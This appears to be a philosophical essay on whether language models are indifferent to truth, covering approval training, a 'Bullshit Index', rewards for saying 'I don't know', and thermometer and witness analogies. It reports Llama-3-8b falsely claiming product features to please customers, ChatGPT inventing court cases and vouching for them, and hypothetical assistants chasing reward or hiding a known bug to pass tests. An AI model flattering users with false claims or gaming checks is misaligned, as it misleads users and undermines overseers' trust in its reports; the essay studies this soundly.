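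| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After this training, more than 80% of the replies got the highest satisfaction rating. Liang and colleagues also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the products, and concluded that the training had made them "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than it had confused them about the facts. But Llama-3-8b still claimed the feature about 30 percentage points more often when the product had it than when it didn't.

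When people give their approval seems to matter. A customer may be delighted to hear that the cheap television is OLED, but much less so once it is on her wall and she can see that it isn't. Her approval at that point would be closer to a check on accuracy. Liang and colleagues report that they greatly reduced the problem by simulating what would happen after the conversation and showing raters the outcome before they gave their ratings.

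### A number for indifference

To measure something like Frankfurt's indifference to truth, Liang and colleagues compare what a model claims with how probable it takes the claim to be. Let *p* be the probability the model gives a statement, and let *y* be 1 if it claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. Then

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between *p* and *y*:

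r = (average p when y = 1 − average p when y = 0) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, and q is the share of statements that the model claims are true.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the last two false, the average probabilities of the two groups are 0.8 and 0.2, σ is about 0.32, and r is about 0.95, so the index is about 0.05. If it instead claims that the first and last are true and the middle two false, both averages are 0.5 and the index is 1. A liar who reversed every answer in the first case would have a correlation of about −0.95 but the same index as an honest speaker, because his claims would depend just as closely on his beliefs.

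In the shop, training for approval raised the index by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355.

The index assumes that a model has something like beliefs that its claims can depend on. Two earlier critics, Bergstrom and Ogbunu, defined chatbots' bullshit by their designers' intentions because they thought AI had no beliefs in any meaningful sense. Liang and colleagues instead refer to a model's "effective belief", which they measure as the probability the model gives to the first token of the answer to a multiple-choice question.

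This probability is also part of the model's output, so the index compares two ways of answering, much as MASK does. If the probabilities poorly measure what a model takes to be true, the correlation will be low and the index high, even if the model's claims closely follow its view. But a poor measure can't easily explain why the index rose unless the training also made the multiple-choice answers a worse guide to the model's view.

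The very high index values that Liang and colleagues report for GPT-4o-mini (0.952) and GPT-4o (0.987) in a wider range of sales and advice scenarios are more doubtful. This test used only cases where the model had unfavourable information. If a model gives much the same probability in all such cases, there is little variation for its claims to track, and the index can be close to 1 even for a perfectly careful speaker. The correlation they print for GPT-4o-mini, −0.48, would also give an index of 0.52 by their formula, rather than the reported 0.952.

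The index can also miss *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements. A financial adviser palters if she mentions a fund's strong past returns but not its high risks. She believes what she says, so she could have a low index and still cost her clients a lot of money. In the shop, paltering was associated with a fall in the value of customers' choices of 0.49 before training for approval and 0.89 afterwards, on the researchers' scale. After this training, it did more damage than unsupported claims.

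### Why models guess

Rewarding right answers can teach a model to say things it has little reason to think are true. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 60% sure of an answer will score 0.6 points on average by giving it, and nothing by admitting that she isn't sure. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Under this scoring, "I don't know" is never the best reply. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

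Now suppose that a wrong answer costs three points. The same guess is worth

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points

on average, so the student does better by saying that she doesn't know. More generally, if a wrong answer costs k points and the student's degree of belief is c, answering is worthwhile when c − (1 − c) × k is greater than zero, which means that

c > k/(k + 1).

With k = 3, she should answer only if she is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, which is 9 points for a threshold of 90%. (For 75% they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) Without a stated threshold, a model lacks the information to set the right level of caution, and a model that suits one user will answer too rarely or too often for another.

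The scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Kalai and colleagues use these figures to show that ranking models by right answers alone favours guessing. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini would have scored higher by declining every question, because it got more answers wrong than right.

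### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can use the same scoring as a reward during training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common version that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and a fixed negative reward for a mistake. The paper's own method lets developers control how confident a model should be before it answers, and largely preserves the model's general abilities.

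Such rewards do seem to reduce mistakes, but they can also lower accuracy. In experiments with several models, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without greatly harming performance, especially in larger models. Developers can adjust the size of that reward to balance accuracy against avoiding invented facts. According to *TIAR* (2026), Wei and colleagues reduced hallucinations by 19.1% in 2025 with a reward that distinguished right answers, wrong answers and refusals to guess.

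The same reward for declining to answer may not suit every question. If the reward is too high, a model may give up on a hard question that it could have answered by searching a little longer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which is about models that search for information, therefore adjusts the reward for each question, based partly on how often the model could answer it before this training.

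Training for approval can also teach a model to admit ignorance if raters prefer an honest "I don't know" to an invented answer. *KARL* (2026) notes that developers have trained models on such preferences with some success, but that this takes a lot of carefully chosen data. An automatic check takes less work because it requires only the right answer.

A model can be more informative than "I don't know" by saying how sure it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues train models to reason about a question and then give both an answer and a degree of confidence, q. The reward is

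R = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model whose answer has a 60% chance of being right would earn 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average by claiming to be certain. By stating 60%, it would earn

0.6 − (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.36.

An answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average if the model states its confidence as p, and no other stated confidence earns more. A model that avoids the deduction by giving an answer sure to be wrong, with a confidence of zero, earns nothing. The model therefore does best by finding the most likely answer and accurately reporting how likely it is. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of rewards to train models on their confidence with little loss of accuracy.

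Admitting a mistake after making it is harder because the model has to detect that its answer was wrong, and the models in Yang and Jia's experiments didn't always do so. Rewarding a model for admitting errors may therefore have little effect on mistakes it can't recognise, and could teach it to apologise for correct answers.

### What trying requires

It makes sense to say that a dog chasing a ball is trying to get it, because the dog changes its route when something is in the way and stops running once it has the ball. A wind-up car that rolls through a doorway isn't trying to reach the next room. It gets there because somebody pointed it at the door, and if a chair were in the way, the car would push against it until its spring ran down.

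In the sense used here, a system tries to do something if it adjusts its behaviour to bring it about, including in new circumstances. Trying doesn't require a conscious plan, and it may require less than caring about the result, but it requires more than a good record. A model trained to decline questions about birthdays will make fewer false statements about them, but it may have learned only a habit of declining. Kalai and colleagues mention that developers can stop a model from opening too many replies with "Certainly" by adding a single test for it. That change wouldn't show that the model had begun trying to vary its prose.

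Some assistants behave more like the dog. An assistant might find that two web pages disagree about a date, look for the original record, and change its answer when the record supports the less popular page. This is hard to describe as a fixed habit, because what the assistant does next depends on what it finds. On an interpretationist view, we can say the assistant is trying to get the date right if that description also helps us predict what it will do when the record is missing. But the behaviour would also make sense if the assistant were trying to give the answer that a checker will accept.

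### The truth or the answer key

Suppose that a developer trains a model on 1,000 questions and rewards it when its answers match a key, but 20 of the answers in the key are wrong. A model that always gave the true answer would score 980, while one that always gave the key's answer would score 1,000. If each mismatch cost three points, the truthful model would score only

980 − 20 × 3 = 920.

The penalty that discourages guessing therefore also lowers the model's score for a true answer when the key is wrong. The reward never favours truth over the key, because the developer can reward truth only through some check. Replacing the key with raters, a second model or a program's test results changes which mistakes get through, but some mistakes can always get through.

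A model usually can't tell which answers in the key are wrong, so its best way to match the key is to work out what is true. Training for accuracy therefore gives us good reason to expect a model to track the truth on the questions it was trained on and similar ones, but much less reason to think the model is aiming at truth.

We also can't infer what a model aims at from the fact that training favoured true answers. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet things because sweet food contained energy, but people also enjoy sweeteners that contain almost none. The effect that explains why a trait exists needn't be what its owner pursues. Similarly, training may have selected a model for giving correct answers, but the model may still pursue high scores, or follow many separate habits that happened to earn them.

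To tell these possibilities apart, we would have to look at cases where truth and reward conflict. In the shop example, truth conflicted with approval. The assistant's list showed that the television lacked the feature, but the customer would be happier to hear otherwise, and after training for approval Llama-3-8b usually answered that the television had it. The success of rewards for "I don't know" doesn't give us similar evidence, because in ordinary tests of these methods the replies that earn the reward are also the accurate ones.

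Researchers could create a conflict between scoring well and telling the truth by telling a model that the answer key wrongly credits Giuseppe Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete, then asking who really proved it. A model trying to tell the truth should answer "Gödel", even though "Peano" would score a point. The question has to ask explicitly for the truth, because otherwise a model might answer "Peano" after reasonably taking the question to be about the key.

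Researchers could also change how they reward confidence. Suppose they tell a model trained by Damani and colleagues' method that it will now receive its stated confidence in points if its answer is right, and nothing if it is wrong. If it is 60% sure, stating 60% earns 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 points on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.6. A model trying to maximise its score would therefore exaggerate. A model that still said 60% would score lower, but it might only be answering out of habit, so researchers would also need to test it in situations unlike its training.

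Suppose an assistant writes a program that passes all the developer's tests, then notices that it gives the wrong date in leap years. The user asks whether the program works. An assistant trying to tell the user the truth would mention leap years, while one trying only to pass the tests would have no reason to. If the truthful assistant only suspected the fault, it might test the program with the date 29 February before replying. This behaviour would be better evidence than a high score on factual questions that the assistant is trying to tell the truth, especially if it did the same with spreadsheets, travel plans and other work where nobody had rewarded it for admitting faults.

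Even an assistant that passed all these tests might have learned to satisfy a more demanding checker who looks for this sort of honesty. But if the imagined checker rewards the assistant for saying what is true in every situation, including those the assistant has good reason to think nobody will check, then "trying to satisfy the checker" predicts the same behaviour as "trying to tell the truth". An interpretationist would then have no reason to prefer the first description. A representationalist could still look for internal states that represent a grader and test whether altering them changes what the assistant says.

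### How Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply

Hicks and his co-authors also argue that language models have no intentions, so they could reply that training makes no difference. But this reply leaves the notion of indifference unexplained, and it gives up the contrast between models whose claims follow the facts closely and models that say whatever a customer wants to hear.

If models do have intentions, Hicks and his co-authors could say that accuracy training has only changed whom a model tries to convince, from human readers to a checker. They might compare the model to a student who learns the causes of the First World War only for the marks.

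But that student isn't bullshitting when she writes down the right causes, because she has to find out what they were to get the marks. Frankfurt didn't count liars as indifferent to truth either. By the same standard, a model that works out the correct answer to get a reward isn't indifferent to truth on that question. Unlike a bullshitter, it uses the truth, though perhaps only as a means.

Their best reply would be to limit the charge to areas where training rewards only approval. Their description of a system that aims to be convincing still fits quite well there, and the shop experiment gives them better evidence for it than they had in 2024. Developers can check a sum, a date or a program's output much more easily than they can check whether an essay is insightful or a sales pitch leaves out something important. The same assistant could therefore be bullshitting about a television but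 not about long division.

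## Thermometers and reference books: does truthfulness require caring about truth?

A thermometer doesn't try to do anything and an encyclopaedia has no beliefs, but both can be right or wrong. If they can be right without trying to be, perhaps a chatbot can be truthful whether or not it aims at truth.

### What makes an instrument or a book wrong

Suppose the thermometer hangs in full sun and shows 38 degrees when the air is at 24. The liquid inside has expanded as physics predicts, and 38 may be a very good measure of how hot the thermometer is. The reading is wrong because the people who made and hung the thermometer wanted it to measure the air temperature. Users can also give a thing a purpose that no maker intended. Rhododendron leaves curl in hard frost, so a gardener might glance at hers to decide whether she needs a coat. If drought has curled them, they mislead her.

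We can say this without crediting the thermometer or the leaves with a mind. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* observes that most people deny that calculators think but readily say that they add and divide. Shanahan points out that we may say a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed, but nobody asks the watch to get it right next time. We reset it or stop using it.

The sentences in an encyclopaedia have their ordinary meanings, so an entry with the wrong date for a battle is false even if its author knew the right date and the printer swapped two digits. Whether an entry is sincere, however, depends on what its writers and editors believed. The *New Columbia Encyclopedia* of 1975 had an entry on Lillian Virginia Mountweazel, a photographer who never existed. The usual explanation is that the editors invented her to catch anyone who copied their work. Her entry is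 false, like the misprinted date, but it is also insincere. Shanahan allows that an encyclopaedia "contains" knowledge, but says that "Wikipedia knew" would be a figure of speech. "The encyclopaedia lied about Mountweazel" would also be a figure of speech, because it was the editors who were insincere.

A chatbot's sentences have ordinary meanings, like an encyclopaedia's, but usually nobody has written or checked them. The six court decisions that ChatGPT invented for Steven Schwartz didn't express any legal editor's beliefs. We could instead judge the chatbot as an instrument, by the purpose its makers and users give it, but that purpose varies more than a thermometer's. People use the same chatbot for legal research, advertising and bedtime stories. A false sentence about a dragon under Bristol would be a mistake in legal research, but not in an advertisement or a bedtime story.

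A tide table may be a closer comparison for a chatbot. A computer calculates hundreds of high tides for Dover, and quite possibly nobody has ever had a belief about the one listed for 4:12 on 3 March. The table is still wrong if that tide peaks at five. The publisher vouches for the method rather than for each entry, and a chatbot's developer could do the same. But tides are regular enough for the publisher to say how large the table's errors are likely to be, and no developer can say that about whatever a user asks next.

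### A standard for statements

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues propose a standard for what an AI system states, regardless of what it believes or why it states it. They compare this with human norms and laws against defamation, perjury and fraud, and think that AI offers a chance to set more precise standards. They call a system *truthful* if it avoids stating falsehoods, *honest* if it avoids stating what it believes to be false, and *undeluded* if its beliefs are true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is also truthful.

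An inspector can check whether a statement is true much more easily than what a system believes. This is a reason to require true statements and not just honesty, even though requiring only honesty might seem fairer, since we don't usually blame people for sincere mistakes. Evans and colleagues also worry about strategic delusion. A company that sells vitamin pills could train its assistant to believe that the pills cure colds. The assistant would pass every test of honesty and mislead as many customers as a liar would. Requiring its statements to be true removes the advantage of training it to believe something false.

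No system can avoid every falsehood, so *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) suggests prohibiting *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. A model isn't negligent if it gives the accepted date of a battle and a newly discovered letter later shows that historians were wrong. An AI legal assistant is negligent if it can search a database of decisions but cites one without looking it up. As systems improve, they can avoid more falsehoods, so the same rule becomes stricter.

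The standard is deliberately limited. A system can meet it by saying nothing, or by misleading people with true statements. The standard doesn't require a system to state the right degree of confidence. It also ignores motive, so it doesn't distinguish a system that avoids falsehoods for its users' sake from one that avoids them only because inspectors might notice. *Truthfulness standards and credibility* adds that such a standard doesn't directly cover fiction, emotional manipulation or implicit suggestion. It also expects that in most tasks a system could sometimes perform better by misleading its users. If a developer stops a system from making false claims about the pills, the system may therefore use smiling families to mislead users more often.

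Someone can care about others and still be negligent. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is negligent even if she cares about cyclists' safety, because the law compares what she did with what a reasonable driver would have done. Evans and colleagues can likewise call a falsehood negligent without making any claim about the system's feelings.

### The rat in the trouser leg

The philosopher John Haugeland thought that caring was essential, at least for understanding language. "The trouble with artificial intelligence," he wrote in 1979, "is that computers don't give a damn." Lemelin (*Haugeland's understanding*, 2025) thinks that language models have since overcome most of the difficulties Haugeland described. One was interpreting the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." A reader needs some common sense to see that the coat, not the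 bathtub, was wet, and ChatGPT can now work this out and explain why.

The remaining difficulty concerns a reader's sense of self. Lancaster University's course notes *The Prospects for AI* reproduce Haugeland's examples. In one, a friend of his had a pet rat that followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, which ran so far up her trouser leg that she had to let down her jeans, "very sheepishly", and pull it out, to applause from passers-by. German has several words for "sheepish", some closer to "stupid" and others to "bashful". Haugeland argued that a translator must appreciate how embarrassing the incident was to choose the right one, and that only something with a sense of itself can appreciate that embarrassment.

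In another story, Ralph asks Lucifer why he was thrown out of heaven. Lucifer sits on a rock and has Ralph praise him. After some hours Ralph gets bored and suggests that they take turns, and Lucifer sighs, "That's all I said." Haugeland thought we find this funny because we know what it is like to feel guilty and pretend that we made only a small slip. He also used Aesop's fable about a farmer whose son stepped on a snake and died of the bite. The farmer cuts off the snake's tail, the snake attacks his animals, and the farmer brings it sweets and proposes that they forget the whole thing. The snake refuses, because the farmer can never forget his son and the snake can never forget its tail.

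The rat example now looks wrong as a prediction about translation, since it would be surprising if a current model chose the German word for "stupid". Lemelin doesn't think such successes refute Haugeland. On his reading, caring is what makes any ability a form of understanding, rather than being one more ability, so without it a model's skill with text isn't even reading. His example is a biologist studying cell division. If she cares about getting things right, she can't draw boundaries wherever she likes, and has to accept the details of what she observes as evidence against her when they don't fit. The result matters to her goals, her self-esteem and her life with other people.

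The biologist shows how caring can lead to truth, but her self-esteem doesn't seem to be what helps. A colleague with much less self-esteem at stake might find it easier to admit that her favourite theory was wrong. If what matters is letting the observations correct the theory, we still need an argument that only something with a self to protect can do that. Haugeland wrote only that machines lack a personality "at present", and an essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) draws on his work to argue that we might eventually make computers give a damn.

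### Reckoning, judgment and taking trouble

Haugeland introduced an essay on cognitive science with Thomas Hobbes's 1651 remark that "reasoning is but reckoning", which Haugeland called the earliest expression of the view that thinking is computation. In a 2019 book, Brian Cantwell Smith used "reckoning" for what computers already do well and contrasted it with *judgment*. Reckoning is working things out from representations. Judgment also involves holding those representations answerable to the world and caring when the two don't match.

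Suppose a shop's stock program subtracts the day's sales and reports minus three chairs in the warehouse. The arithmetic may be correct, but a clerk with judgment would know that a warehouse can't contain minus three chairs and would go and look. She uses the figures to find out about the chairs, but the program has access only to the figures. Shanahan, drawing on Smith, argues that a system needs to "authentically engage" with the world before we can properly say it has beliefs.

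Bernard Williams, who coined the phrase about belief aiming at truth, identified *accuracy* and *sincerity* as two virtues of truth in his 2002 book *Truth and Truthfulness*. An accurate person does her best to have true beliefs, which includes taking trouble to find out and resisting wishful thinking. Suppose two people are asked when the last train leaves on Sunday, and both say 9:14. One is remembering the weekday timetable, while the other has looked up the Sunday one because she knows they often differ. If the last train leaves at the same time on both timetables, both answers are true and sincere, but only the second person has shown accuracy in Williams's sense.

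A thermometer is accurate in the ordinary sense without making any effort, and that is enough for truthfulness if truthfulness just means reliably saying what is true. Williams was describing a virtue, which requires more than a good record. But much of what accuracy in his sense requires is observable behavior, such as checking the Sunday timetable, and a system that feels no embarrassment might do that too.

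### An answer taken back

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that nothing a model does on its own could be enough. Like philosophers who treat assertion as a commitment, he holds that people who make claims take part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, he thinks this practice explains how anything comes to represent the world, rather than the other way round. He therefore calls a world model, a system's internal picture of how things are, "a representation without a practice". In his view, a more detailed picture would only give people a more elaborate object to interpret, and when a model's output is wrong, the mistake isn't the model's because it never committed itself to anything.

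An AI legal assistant might tell its user that a 1994 decision supports her case, then search for the decision, find that it doesn't exist, and write that it was wrong to cite it, leaving her with a weaker case than she had hoped. On Fenoglio's account, the assistant has produced a second output without withdrawing the first, and the user decides what to make of both. He argues that better behaviour wouldn't change this, because the assistant lacks a position among people who can challenge and sanction it, and "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

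One can answer Fenoglio with a functional view of caring, on which to care about truth is to detect certain errors, correct them and make sacrifices to avoid them. The assistant detected an error, corrected it, and spent time on a search whose result the user would not like. An assistant that left the invented decision in place did none of this. Fenoglio's account puts the two assistants in the same position, although the difference between them is what the user most needs to know.

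One objection to the functional view is that it counts too many systems as caring. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is cold, but we don't think it cares about the room. But the thermostat detects only a difference between its sensor reading and its setting. If the sensor sticks at 20 degrees, the thermostat will leave the heating off while ice forms on the windows. To count as caring about the temperature, a system would also have to respond to the ice by doubting the sensor, much as the clerk doubted the figure for chairs. The functional view can therefore include much of what Smith means by judgment. Caring then comes in degrees, and most systems that correct errors have very little of it.

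The costs a system bears should also depend on how much an error matters. Suppose an assistant has a 2% chance of being wrong about a drug dose and the same chance of being wrong about a pub quiz answer. A wrong dose counts as a loss of 1,000 points, a wrong quiz answer as a loss of 10, and a search that would catch either error costs 5. Searching saves an average of

0.02 × 1,000 = 20 points

for the dose, but only 0.2 for the quiz. An assistant that searches before giving the dose and not before the quiz answer is taking trouble where it matters. One that searches for both may only be following a rule to search.

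Fenoglio would ask who decided that a wrong dose loses 1,000 points. He raises this problem for a design by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, in which a system's internal picture leaves out whatever is irrelevant to its task. In Fenoglio's view, the engineers who set the task also decide what is relevant, whereas people in a practice can argue about what should matter. But a medical student also learns from others how dangerous a wrong dose is, and we don't conclude that she is indifferent to it. She can later dispute what she was taught. An assistant that could never do so would care about truth in a more limited way, but it would still differ from one that cites whatever sounds right.

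Haugeland would still object that the assistant has nothing to lose, since the company pays for the search and the assistant feels no shame if the dose is wrong. But the doctor who checks a dose isn't the one who will be ill, and a patient might prefer a doctor who checks for the patient's sake to one who checks to avoid embarrassment. Anyone who thinks caring must involve feeling can say that the assistant is careful but doesn't care. Being careful is enough for the part of Williams's accuracy that involves taking trouble, but sincerity also requires a belief for the assistant's words to match.

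### Relying on an instrument, trusting a witness

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished reliance from trust using the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who, according to a well-known story, could set their clocks by his punctual walks. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because he had never agreed to tell them the time. We rely on a thermometer in the same way, because it has been accurate in the past.

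It is reasonable to rely on an instrument only in conditions its track record covers. A thermometer often has its range printed on it, and a careful user ignores readings outside that range. A chatbot has no stated range, and a lawyer can't test it on every kind of question she may ask. So whether it checks its answers matters even to someone who regards it only as an instrument. A good record on contract law is little evidence of reliability on aviation law, but an assistant that looks up decisions and withdraws the ones it can't find is more likely to be reliable on both. Rewards for accuracy during training give her some reason to expect this, but only for questions like those the developer could check.

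Trusting a witness involves more than trusting a thermometer or a reference book. When she tells the court what she saw, she offers her word as a reason to believe it and accepts the consequences if she is lying. Lawyers can ask her how good the light was and whether she knows the defendant. A chatbot can answer similar questions about its claims, but on several accounts of assertion it can't give its word, and it isn't clear that its answers are sincere. The judge in Mata's case could sanction the lawyers but not ChatGPT. Fenoglio's argument is strongest when applied to this kind of trust.

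A second witness is valuable because she can be wrong independently of the first. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and two witnesses who haven't spoken to each other are each right 90% of the time. If they agree, the probability that they are right is

(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.988.

Two thermometers with the same manufacturing fault may agree every time, but their agreement adds no evidence that the reading is correct. Before the invented decisions came to light, Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of them was a real case, and it replied that it was. He treated this reply as independent confirmation, but it came from the same system that had invented the case.
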